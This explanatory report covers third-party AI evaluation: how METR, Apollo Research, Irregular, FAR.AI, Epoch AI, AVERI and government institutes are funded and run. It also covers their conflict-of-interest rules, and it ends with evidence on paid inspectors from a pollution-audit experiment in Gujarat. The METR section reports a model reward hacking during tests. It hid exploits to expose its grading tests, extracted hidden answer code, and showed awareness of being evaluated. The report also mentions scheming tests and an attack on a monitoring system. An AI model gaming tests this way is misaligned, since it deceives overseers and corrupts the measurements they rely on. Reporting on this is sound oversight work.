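# Third-party AI evaluation as research and as a paid service: incentives, independence and rigour

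## What do third-party AI evaluators do, and how does research differ from a paid service?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system by an organisation that is neither its developer nor its customer. Nonprofits, private firms and government institutes do this work, often on the same model. The developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes the model's tests and known risks. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises work by METR, a nonprofit that studies autonomous AI agents; SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk; Irregular, a security lab; the UK government's AI Security Institute; and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

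Some third-party evaluators treat testing as research and are funded by donations or public money. Others sell testing as a service, sometimes to the companies whose models they examine, and many do both. Whether the funding source matters depends on what an evaluation involves and who makes the decisions at each step.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and published the terms of the work along with the results. This was a pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before a model's public release, so nobody outside OpenAI could have run it without OpenAI's permission.

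METR's report does not record who made first contact. The developer has more influence at this stage, if only because it holds the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth up to the developer.

The evaluator then signs a contract, which in METR's case was what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements rarely become public, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from several. METR's own terms may differ. Under the published terms, the evaluator may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand.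 Confidential information covers unreleased models, anything the evaluator discovers by using them, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator also takes on security duties. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

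OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. METR also received a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions on what it will answer, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it replies. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent.

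Evaluators should choose tasks that fit the question they are asking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to state why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure, and only then pick a test and check that it measures that thing. The guidance mainly concerns automatically graded question sets. The network leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though it thinks many of the same practices apply. METR wanted to know how much software work the model could do alone, so it measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, here half the time. It used its own suite of software tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.

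A model cannot do such tasks without a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it acts. METR reported its results using a harness called ReAct, which it has also used on other models. Using the same harness makes scores comparable, but it may hold a particular model back. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness preserved the relevant context as the run grew longer. Getting the best performance a model is capable of is called elicitation, and it takes money as well as skill. OpenAI cites tests in which the UK institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the units of text a model processes). Performance rose by up to 59 percent and was still climbing at 100 million tokens, so a score from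 such a run is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Scoring turned out to be the hard part. GPT-5.6 Sol often engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut that does not show the ability being measured. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same harness, though it cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. The treatment of these attempts decides the result:

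| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | beyond 270 hours | outside the suite's reliable range |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, basing this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion most readers would care about therefore rested partly on the developer's own evidence. METR also noticed the model reasoning about the test environment. This is a sign of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

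OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report before METR published it. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR could freely publish anything based on information that is now public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block publication of conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

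The last step is the paragraph in the system card, which OpenAI wrote and labelled as its own summary, with a link to METR's report. It is accurate on the main points: the unusual rate of cheating, the unreliable measurement and the judgement about automated research. But OpenAI left out all three estimates and did not mention its right of approval. It also added its own explanation, that the behaviour may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence.

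### Tests, reviews and audits

Most of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was testing the model. Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are safe enough. The evaluator examines the argument and the evidence behind it, and may run no tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic supplied the unredacted text. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from models of this level automating research and development is very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public cannot see.

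A review can catch errors that no test would reveal, such as a developer concluding that a danger is absent because it found no evidence of one. But as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, documents describe how a safeguard should work and show little about how it performs under stress. Sometimes a review is the only practical option. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to behave as dangerously as possible, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. The company asked outsiders to criticise the method because few of them had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment.

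An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, and is broader than either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the audits they propose for leading AI companies as rigorous outside verification of safety and security claims, and evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its information security, the models it uses only internally and how its managers decide what is safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that even a rigorous test of one model can mislead if readers take it as a verdict on the whole organisation. They place the best current practice on the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

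People have confused tests with audits since the first well-known evaluations of this kind. In 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took this for an audit. In a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. It gave three reasons. The work was done under non-disclosure agreements, so METR was neither allowed nor obliged to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release. And the team's access was too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR said its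 top priority was developing the science of evaluation, which governments, companies or other third parties could then apply.

METR's role has since grown. It now describes itself as a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it publishes both measurement research and applied assessments. Its *Updates* for October and November 2026 include two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system to find its weaknesses. METR's access has also improved, and it had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, but the warning about oversight it attached to that evaluation is close to the one it gave in 2024.

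### Five questions about control

Evaluation research here means testing in which the evaluator chooses the questions, someone other than the developer pays, and the evaluator intends to publish the results. Commissioned evaluation is testing that a developer requests, pays for and usually schedules. This payment arrangement is called developer-pays. The two are ends of a range, and much real work falls between them, because each label combines the answers to five separate questions: who pays, who starts the work, who sets its scope, who controls access to the model, and who decides on publication.

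METR was not paid for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for such work, although AI companies do supply access and free tokens. METR chose the task suite and scoring method, but OpenAI controlled access and could have blocked part of the report. METR had more freedom in its June 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which was also unpaid. METR lists that evaluation as having no company involvement, and it needed no developer's consent to start or to publish.

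Apollo Research states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, and that it refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, so it probably paid for Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither Apollo's policy nor OpenAI's general account gives terms for that job. The work itself resembles research, because Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), and there are no settled methods for studying these. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. A low figure is hard to interpret, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI describes independent evaluations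 of this type as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, and its published contract terms allow academic publication after approval. If those terms are typical, the paid evaluator and the unpaid one both needed OpenAI's consent to publish.

Scope is hard to assign because one organisation may write a test and another may run it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing and conducting evaluations can be blurred. In the GPT-5.6 system card, for example, OpenAI put 350 virology questions from SecureBio to GPT-5.6 Sol and reported a score of 55.5 percent, while SecureBio ran its own Virology Capabilities Test and reported 53.5 percent for its strongest configuration. A developer can also shape the method without choosing the tasks. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models'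 capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. The technical reason is sound, since a poor harness hides ability, but the request gives the company under test some influence over how others test it.

### Four outcomes to judge

An evaluator is independent when nobody with a stake in the result can change its methods, its conclusions or what it publishes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence, so those with a stake include donors and governments as well as developers.

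Rigour is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim. It includes the choice of tasks, the strength of elicitation and the search for reward hacking and other distortions. Independence does not guarantee rigour, and a developer's own staff can do excellent work. Rigorous work also does not always produce a usable number. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed that the test no longer gave a reliable answer.

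An evaluation is reproducible if another competent team could repeat it and get roughly the same result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as the International Network points out. Pre-deployment evaluations are difficult to reproduce because few outsiders will ever have access to the version without guardrails or the raw chain of thought that METR had.

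Capacity, meaning the people, organisations, money and equipment available for all this work, is currently small. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity.

Improving one of these can worsen another. Evaluators often keep a private test set, withholding the questions so that developers cannot train models on them. This protects rigour, because a high score is less likely to come from memory, but it also stops other researchers from checking the questions or running the test themselves.

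## Who evaluates the leading models, and who pays them?

Developers still do most of the testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. The remaining 166 or so average slightly more than two per system card.

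These counts of evaluations do not measure how much work each one took or how much it mattered to the decision to release a model. The line between internal and external evaluations can also be blurry. For example, OpenAI itself tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's virology questions, and that test could reasonably be counted as either.

The mapping describes few visible outside evaluators. The same ones work with several developers, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs among their funders. A few funders would appear repeatedly even if money reached evaluators at random, but the paper finds that funding is significantly more concentrated than that. This is a fairly weak comparison, because donors do not give at random, and a young field with few specialised donors would probably look concentrated even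 if everyone in it were scrupulous. The finding shows that a handful of funders matter a great deal, but not whether they affect what evaluators report.

Evaluators' own publications show that the same organisations work on multiple models. In one week of October 2025, METR published a summary of its advice to OpenAI on gpt-oss and a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Irregular and Apollo Research also work with more than one developer or on several generations of one developer's models. An evaluator that sees many models can usefully compare them, but any blind spot in its methods affects several companies' system cards.

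All the specialised evaluation organisations that Brundage and colleagues identified were in the United States or the United Kingdom. They suspect this reflects a lack of third-party evaluation elsewhere rather than political opposition to it, and note that the risk framework of Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, mentions third-party audits.

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), evaluations happen mainly when leading companies opt in or ask for them, and the companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. This is broadly right, but a developer can decide whether an evaluation happens without paying for it. For example, OpenAI decided whether METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol before release but did not pay METR for the work.

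### What the public record leaves out

The mapping's main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that it can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. Their policies give some idea of how much may be missing.

METR classifies information about its funding and its relationships with AI labs under the same six confidentiality levels it uses for unreleased models, so some of it may not be public. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of mathematical ability, lists its donors and clients in unusual detail. But its *Funders* includes only donations of $70,000 or more and may omit paid projects worth less than $30,000. The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI often cannot comment on its consulting at all. It says in *We are committed to transparency* that non-disclosure agreements can cover the results of its tests on unreleased models.

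Gaps of this kind probably hide fees more than donations. American nonprofits file public tax returns, and FAR.AI posts its own online, but a private company has no similar duty to publish its accounts or name its customers. If so, the mapping may understate how much outside evaluation developers pay for and overstate the dominance of philanthropy, though nobody has measured by how much.

### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

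OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it pays third-party assessors. It offers them direct payment, help with the cost of running models (such as API credits), or both. Some assessors decline compensation because of what OpenAI calls their "organizational philosophy". No payment depends on the results. OpenAI says it offers compensation because the field needs stable funding to last.

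The rule on results removes the crudest conflict of interest, because an assessor cannot earn more from a job by finding fewer problems. But an assessor that hopes for repeat business could still worry that a critical report would hurt its chances, and OpenAI's published terms do not promise to rehire anyone.

OpenAI also defines compensation more broadly than some evaluators do. METR describes its evaluations as unpaid, but the free tokens it receives would count as compensation under OpenAI's definition. The difference matters because long agent tests can use enormous numbers of tokens. Free tokens can't cover salaries, but they let an evaluator run experiments that it would otherwise have to fund from donations or skip.

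### Evaluators that refuse developers' cash

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. Under the contract, METR advises the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

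METR refuses money from AI developers, and also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. These employees may own shares in their company or want it to do well. When METR cannot remove a conflict of interest, its policy is to disclose it in its reports on the companies concerned.

The free tokens are the main exception. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for its wider research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR considers independent funding crucial to choosing the most promising research and keeping it accurate. That is plausible, but it is METR's own judgement, and we can't observe how METR's research would have differed if it had paying clients.

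Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of leading AI companies. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

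AVERI's funders include "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Brundage defended these gifts to Fortune by arguing that the donors know the companies' problems from the inside and want more accountability (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). METR would have to refuse donations from the current employees. Both policies are defensible, because an employee who gives money to an auditing institute is more likely to be a critic than a loyalist, but an outsider can't easily check.

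The institute's other donors include the foundation Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer. According to Brundage, no donor provides a majority of its funding. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer donated because audits could check whether companies comply with the standards it is writing. The insurer therefore has a commercial interest in more audits. This conflict is milder than a developer's interest in a good result, but a policy aimed only at developers' money would not cover it.

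AVERI was set up as a think tank and does not want many audit clients, though it planned from the start to run pilots. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced one such pilot with AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two nonprofits, OpenMined and MLCommons, to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. Asked whether DeepMind had paid, Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work. MINT Research also reports that AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and that no safety score became public, so unpaid work, like paid work, can end in a private report.

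### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research, by contrast, holds that evaluation is skilled work and that its users should pay for it. It wants the field to model itself on larger, established industries. In its published rules from November 2025, Apollo describes charging market rates as its practice until better mechanisms exist, so it does not present payment by developers as the ideal.

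Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome. It also refuses grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from any organisation whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise, a developer could pay an ordinary fee for the test and reward the evaluator separately. Apollo excludes employees from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest, and declines work that would lead to its research being misrepresented.

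These rules address payments around a single evaluation much better than dependence that builds up over years. They set no limit on how much of Apollo's income may come from one developer, so a developer could provide half of it without breaking any of the rules.

Two months later, in January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. It had been a project inside a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles money and legal duties for smaller ones. Apollo Research (2026) said the main reason for the change was growing demand for its evaluations and research, which it expected to keep rising and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale.

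The new company raised seed money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate team to build safety products, the first of which is a tool for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. Apollo planned to offer its products first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, so some of the companies it evaluates could also become customers for its software. The conflict rules from November cover fees, grants and investments from those companies, but do not mention product sales.

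As a safeguard, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. One director in three can raise objections and ask for information but cannot win a vote alone. Philanthropy will still support Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

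As part of the transition, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, which donors had paid for, and the new company bought it at that price. Apollo says it had told its philanthropic funders in advance that the transition was possible, and had discussed the idea publicly since 2023.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, was commercial from early on. The firm runs simulated cyberattacks to see what AI models can do and how well they resist attackers. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* announces $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and reports "millions in annual revenue". Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired the firm to test how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend defences.

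OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular wrote a white paper with Anthropic on protecting data while a model processes it, and Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. Irregular also works with the UK government on vetting models' cyber capabilities. The company says its purpose is to build "practical tools", which it contrasts with governance and theory. Its launch announcement sets out no rules on conflicts of interest, although firms would not normally put them there.

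Apollo and Irregular both stand to gain from selling protection against the dangers they test for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they are paid by the companies they evaluate or sell services to them. An evaluator has a reason to go easy on a developer it wants to keep as a client, but also a reason to emphasise the need for monitoring if it sells monitoring software. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

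Combining attack and defence work also has a practical benefit, because people learn how attacks work by building defences and where defences fail by attacking models. Irregular's clients ask for recommendations as well as scores, and an evaluator that has never built anything might have few to offer. But a firm has a conflict of interest if it later has to judge a safeguard that it designed or sold.

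### Nonprofits that combine grants and fees

FAR.AI charges developers but limits how much it depends on them. Its consulting policy caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, including charities acting on their behalf, at 10 percent of its total annual revenue. Losing any one developer would hurt but would not close the organisation. FAR.AI must also raise at least nine dollars elsewhere for each dollar a developer pays, so the rule would be hard to adopt for an evaluator without generous donors.

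FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that reveal no confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may delay publication to prevent clear harm, such as revealing a weakness before the developer has fixed it, but not to spare a company competitive embarrassment. It has also committed to disclosing what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and whether paid work informed a piece of research. However, non-disclosure agreements often keep individual engagements secret, so readers may learn what share of its revenue comes from developers without learning which ones paid.

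FAR.AI charges market rates so that donors do not subsidise private companies. A free evaluation gives the developer technical advice and an outside test to cite in its system card, so donors who fund one are subsidising the developer. Epoch AI likewise aims for prices at least as high as those of industry consultants. METR refuses fees, so its donors fund evaluations with money they could have spent on research that no company would buy. Those donors may still think the money well spent, because it supports an evaluator whose salaries do not depend on the developer.

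Epoch AI accepts paid work from across the industry. Its public list of this work includes evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic, and several projects for OpenAI. In one of the OpenAI projects, it developed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. Other clients include the hedge fund Bridgewater, the investment firm Sequoia Capital Global Equities, and METR, which had Epoch AI build a software engineering benchmark.

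When choosing projects, Epoch AI weighs whether the work will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It makes exceptions on publication, for instance when advising governments on sensitive topics. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that its work will matter most if AI advances quickly, in which case the investments would have grown. But they give the whole organisation a financial interest in the industry it measures. A rule like Apollo's, which would remove an employee with a stake in the company under evaluation, can't resolve this conflict because the organisation itself holds the investments.

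### Government institutes

Governments fund their own evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI works with the British and American institutes. In the August 2026 Gemini pilot, Singapore's institute ran its own private set of questions, focused on harmful content in the local context. Because these institutes are publicly funded, they don't have to find clients or donors, but their budgets and priorities depend on politicians, and a government may want its AI companies to succeed.

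The institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation. Brundage and colleagues write that the network coordinates joint testing exercises, which spread the work among its members and let them compare methods.

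Public and private evaluators are linked through partnerships, funding and advice. The UK institute is both a partner and a funder of METR. The European AI Office pays METR for technical advice and has consulted Epoch AI. Donations also pay for work that the office needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes grants to FAR.AI and to Apart Research, another AI safety group, to evaluate manipulation by AI models for the office. The $200,000 grant to Apart Research pays for a six-month task force to produce the measurements the office wanted before its enforcement powers took effect in August.

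This arrangement gets urgent work done, perhaps faster than public procurement would. It also means that a private donor helped decide which risks a regulator would be equipped to measure. Founders Pledge has no obvious stake in any developer, so the risk is mainly of skewed priorities rather than results that favour a developer.

### A few donors behind many evaluators

The organisations' own lists support the mapping's finding about concentration, at least among nonprofits. Epoch AI is the clearest case because it publishes amounts. The donations it lists with amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent. That figure excludes small donations, fees and one grant without a stated amount, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower. Still, Epoch AI's survival appears to depend far more on this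 foundation than on any developer.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls it "the biggest funder in the space by far". It supports both AVERI and Epoch AI. Other donors have also supported more than one organisation. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have backed both METR and Epoch AI, directly or through recommendations, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to METR and AVERI.

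Unlike a developer, a donor of this kind usually gains nothing when a particular model passes a test. But a donor can decide which subjects get studied and which organisations survive, and several evaluators would be affected if one foundation changed its mind. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy has helped to fill the gap but is too unpredictable and too small to support the field as it grows. Epoch AI's list illustrates the unpredictability, with general-support grants from Coefficient Giving that range from under $0.2 million to $22.7 million and come at irregular intervals.

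### The conflict rules compared

Evaluators have begun to agree on some minimum standards. A group of them, including AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, the subjects of the forum's conditions include access to models, payment contingent on results and recusal. Although AVERI staff helped write the standard, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" that needs a more ambitious successor.

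OpenAI and Apollo plainly agree on banning fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome. This is the easiest rule to accept, because hardly anyone would defend such fees in public. The rules differ on harder questions: whether to take fees at all, how much of an evaluator's income may come from them, whether a developer's employees may donate, and what else an evaluator may sell to the companies it tests. In the table, "not stated" means that the organisation's policy or announcement gives no terms on that point.

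| Organisation | Main funding | Fees from developers | Free model use | Other products or services | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus a small European AI Office contract | None | Yes, from several developers | Technical advice to the European AI Office | No donations from employees of frontier AI companies; reports disclose remaining conflicts |
| AVERI | Donations | None | API credits from six companies | Not stated | No cash from frontier AI companies or their executives; gifts from other employees allowed |
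| Apollo Research | Fees, venture investment and some philanthropy | Generally fair market value | Not stated | Monitoring tools for AI coding agents | No outcome-dependent fees; no side grants or investments from evaluated companies; staff recusal |
| Irregular | Venture capital and revenue | Yes | Not stated | Security defences and tools | Not stated |
| FAR.AI | Mainly philanthropy | Market rates where practical, up to 10 percent of total revenue | Not stated | Consulting for companies, governments and nonprofits | Leadership approves each engagement; right to publish non-confidential insights; disclosure of developers' share of revenue |
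| Epoch AI | Mainly donations, most of them from Coefficient Giving | Yes, at consultants' prices or above | Not stated | Research for investors, governments and energy organisations | Seeks full editorial independence; discloses industry sponsorship and data access; may hold AI stocks |

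## Does payment by the inspected company bias inspectors in other industries?

Most of these conflict rules assume that a fee from the inspected company can change what an inspector reports. There is little evidence on this from AI, but factories, bond issuers and listed companies have paid their own inspectors for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects. They found widespread false reporting in factory inspections, slightly higher ratings for bonds and no consistent pattern in audits of listed companies. Much seems to depend on how likely an inspector is to be caught misreporting and how much it would then lose.

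### When softening a finding pays

Suppose an inspector finds a problem and expects the client to dislike the report. Softening the finding protects future fees, but the inspector's reputation will suffer if the truth comes out. For an inspector that cares only about money, softening pays when:

(chance that a harsh finding loses the client) × (value of future fees) > (chance of getting caught) × (loss of reputation)

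In an example with invented numbers, a harsh report has a 0.3 chance of losing a client worth $4 million in future fees, so it costs the inspector $1.2 million on average. A softened report has a 0.05 chance of exposure, which would destroy $20 million of business, so it costs $1 million on average, $200,000 less than the harsh report. If the chance of exposure doubles to 0.1, the average cost of softening rises to $2 million and the harsh report becomes cheaper. The two costs are equal when the chance of exposure is 0.06, so a small increase in detection can change which report is cheaper for the inspector.

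Payment by the inspected company affects only what an inspector gains from leniency. Surprise checks, lawsuits and the threat of losing a licence increase what the inspector stands to lose, and they can keep an inspector honest even when the client pays. A large client may increase both the gain and the potential loss, because its fees are worth more and a mistake about it would attract more attention.

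### How shopping adds bias without dishonesty

A company that chooses its own inspector can get a flattering report even if every inspector is honest. Competent inspectors use different methods and make different errors, so some will judge the same company more favourably than others. The company only has to find out which inspectors are lenient and hire one.

Suppose a company can choose among the estimates of three honest inspectors, who are each right on average and whose independent errors follow the same bell curve. The most favourable estimate will be too favourable by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With five inspectors, the figure is about 1.16. Penalties for lying would not reduce this bias, because all the inspectors are honest.

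Shopping for inspectors also shifts business to lenient ones, so strict inspectors must relax their methods or shrink. This happens because the company can choose its inspector, a power that usually comes with payment but can exist without it. An AI developer that pays nobody can still shop by deciding which evaluators get access to its model.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on inspectors' incentives comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired private firms, which were supposed to visit in three seasons each year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the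 state regulator.

Audit teams had to recertify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

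The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the usual system as a control group.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random, by the researchers |
| Source of payment | The plant | A central pool |
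| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009, with the same intended average in 2010 |
| Back-checks (repeat measurements by another team) | None announced | Unannounced, for 20 percent of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From 2010, with fees of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year, they also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

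Under the usual system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent. The back-checks also found 19 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the auditors put 73 percent there, a cluster that honest measurement error would not produce.

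The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so better auditors volunteering for the new scheme can't explain the result. In Gujarat, at least, most of the bias responded to incentives. This is some evidence against an argument from psychology, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial however hard they try.

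Plants under the new rules also polluted less than those in the control group. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

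However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them probably stayed above the limit. They also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 percent of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent of the time when pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit. Honest reporting seems to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was ready to act on the reports.

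The experiment does not show how much of this came from changing who paid. The random assignment, central payment, higher fee and back-checks were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have caused the increase. There is also tentative evidence that the risk of a back-check improved accuracy by itself.

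Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. With central payment but no random assignment, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor. If nobody checked their work, auditors could have taken a higher fee without doing better audits. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

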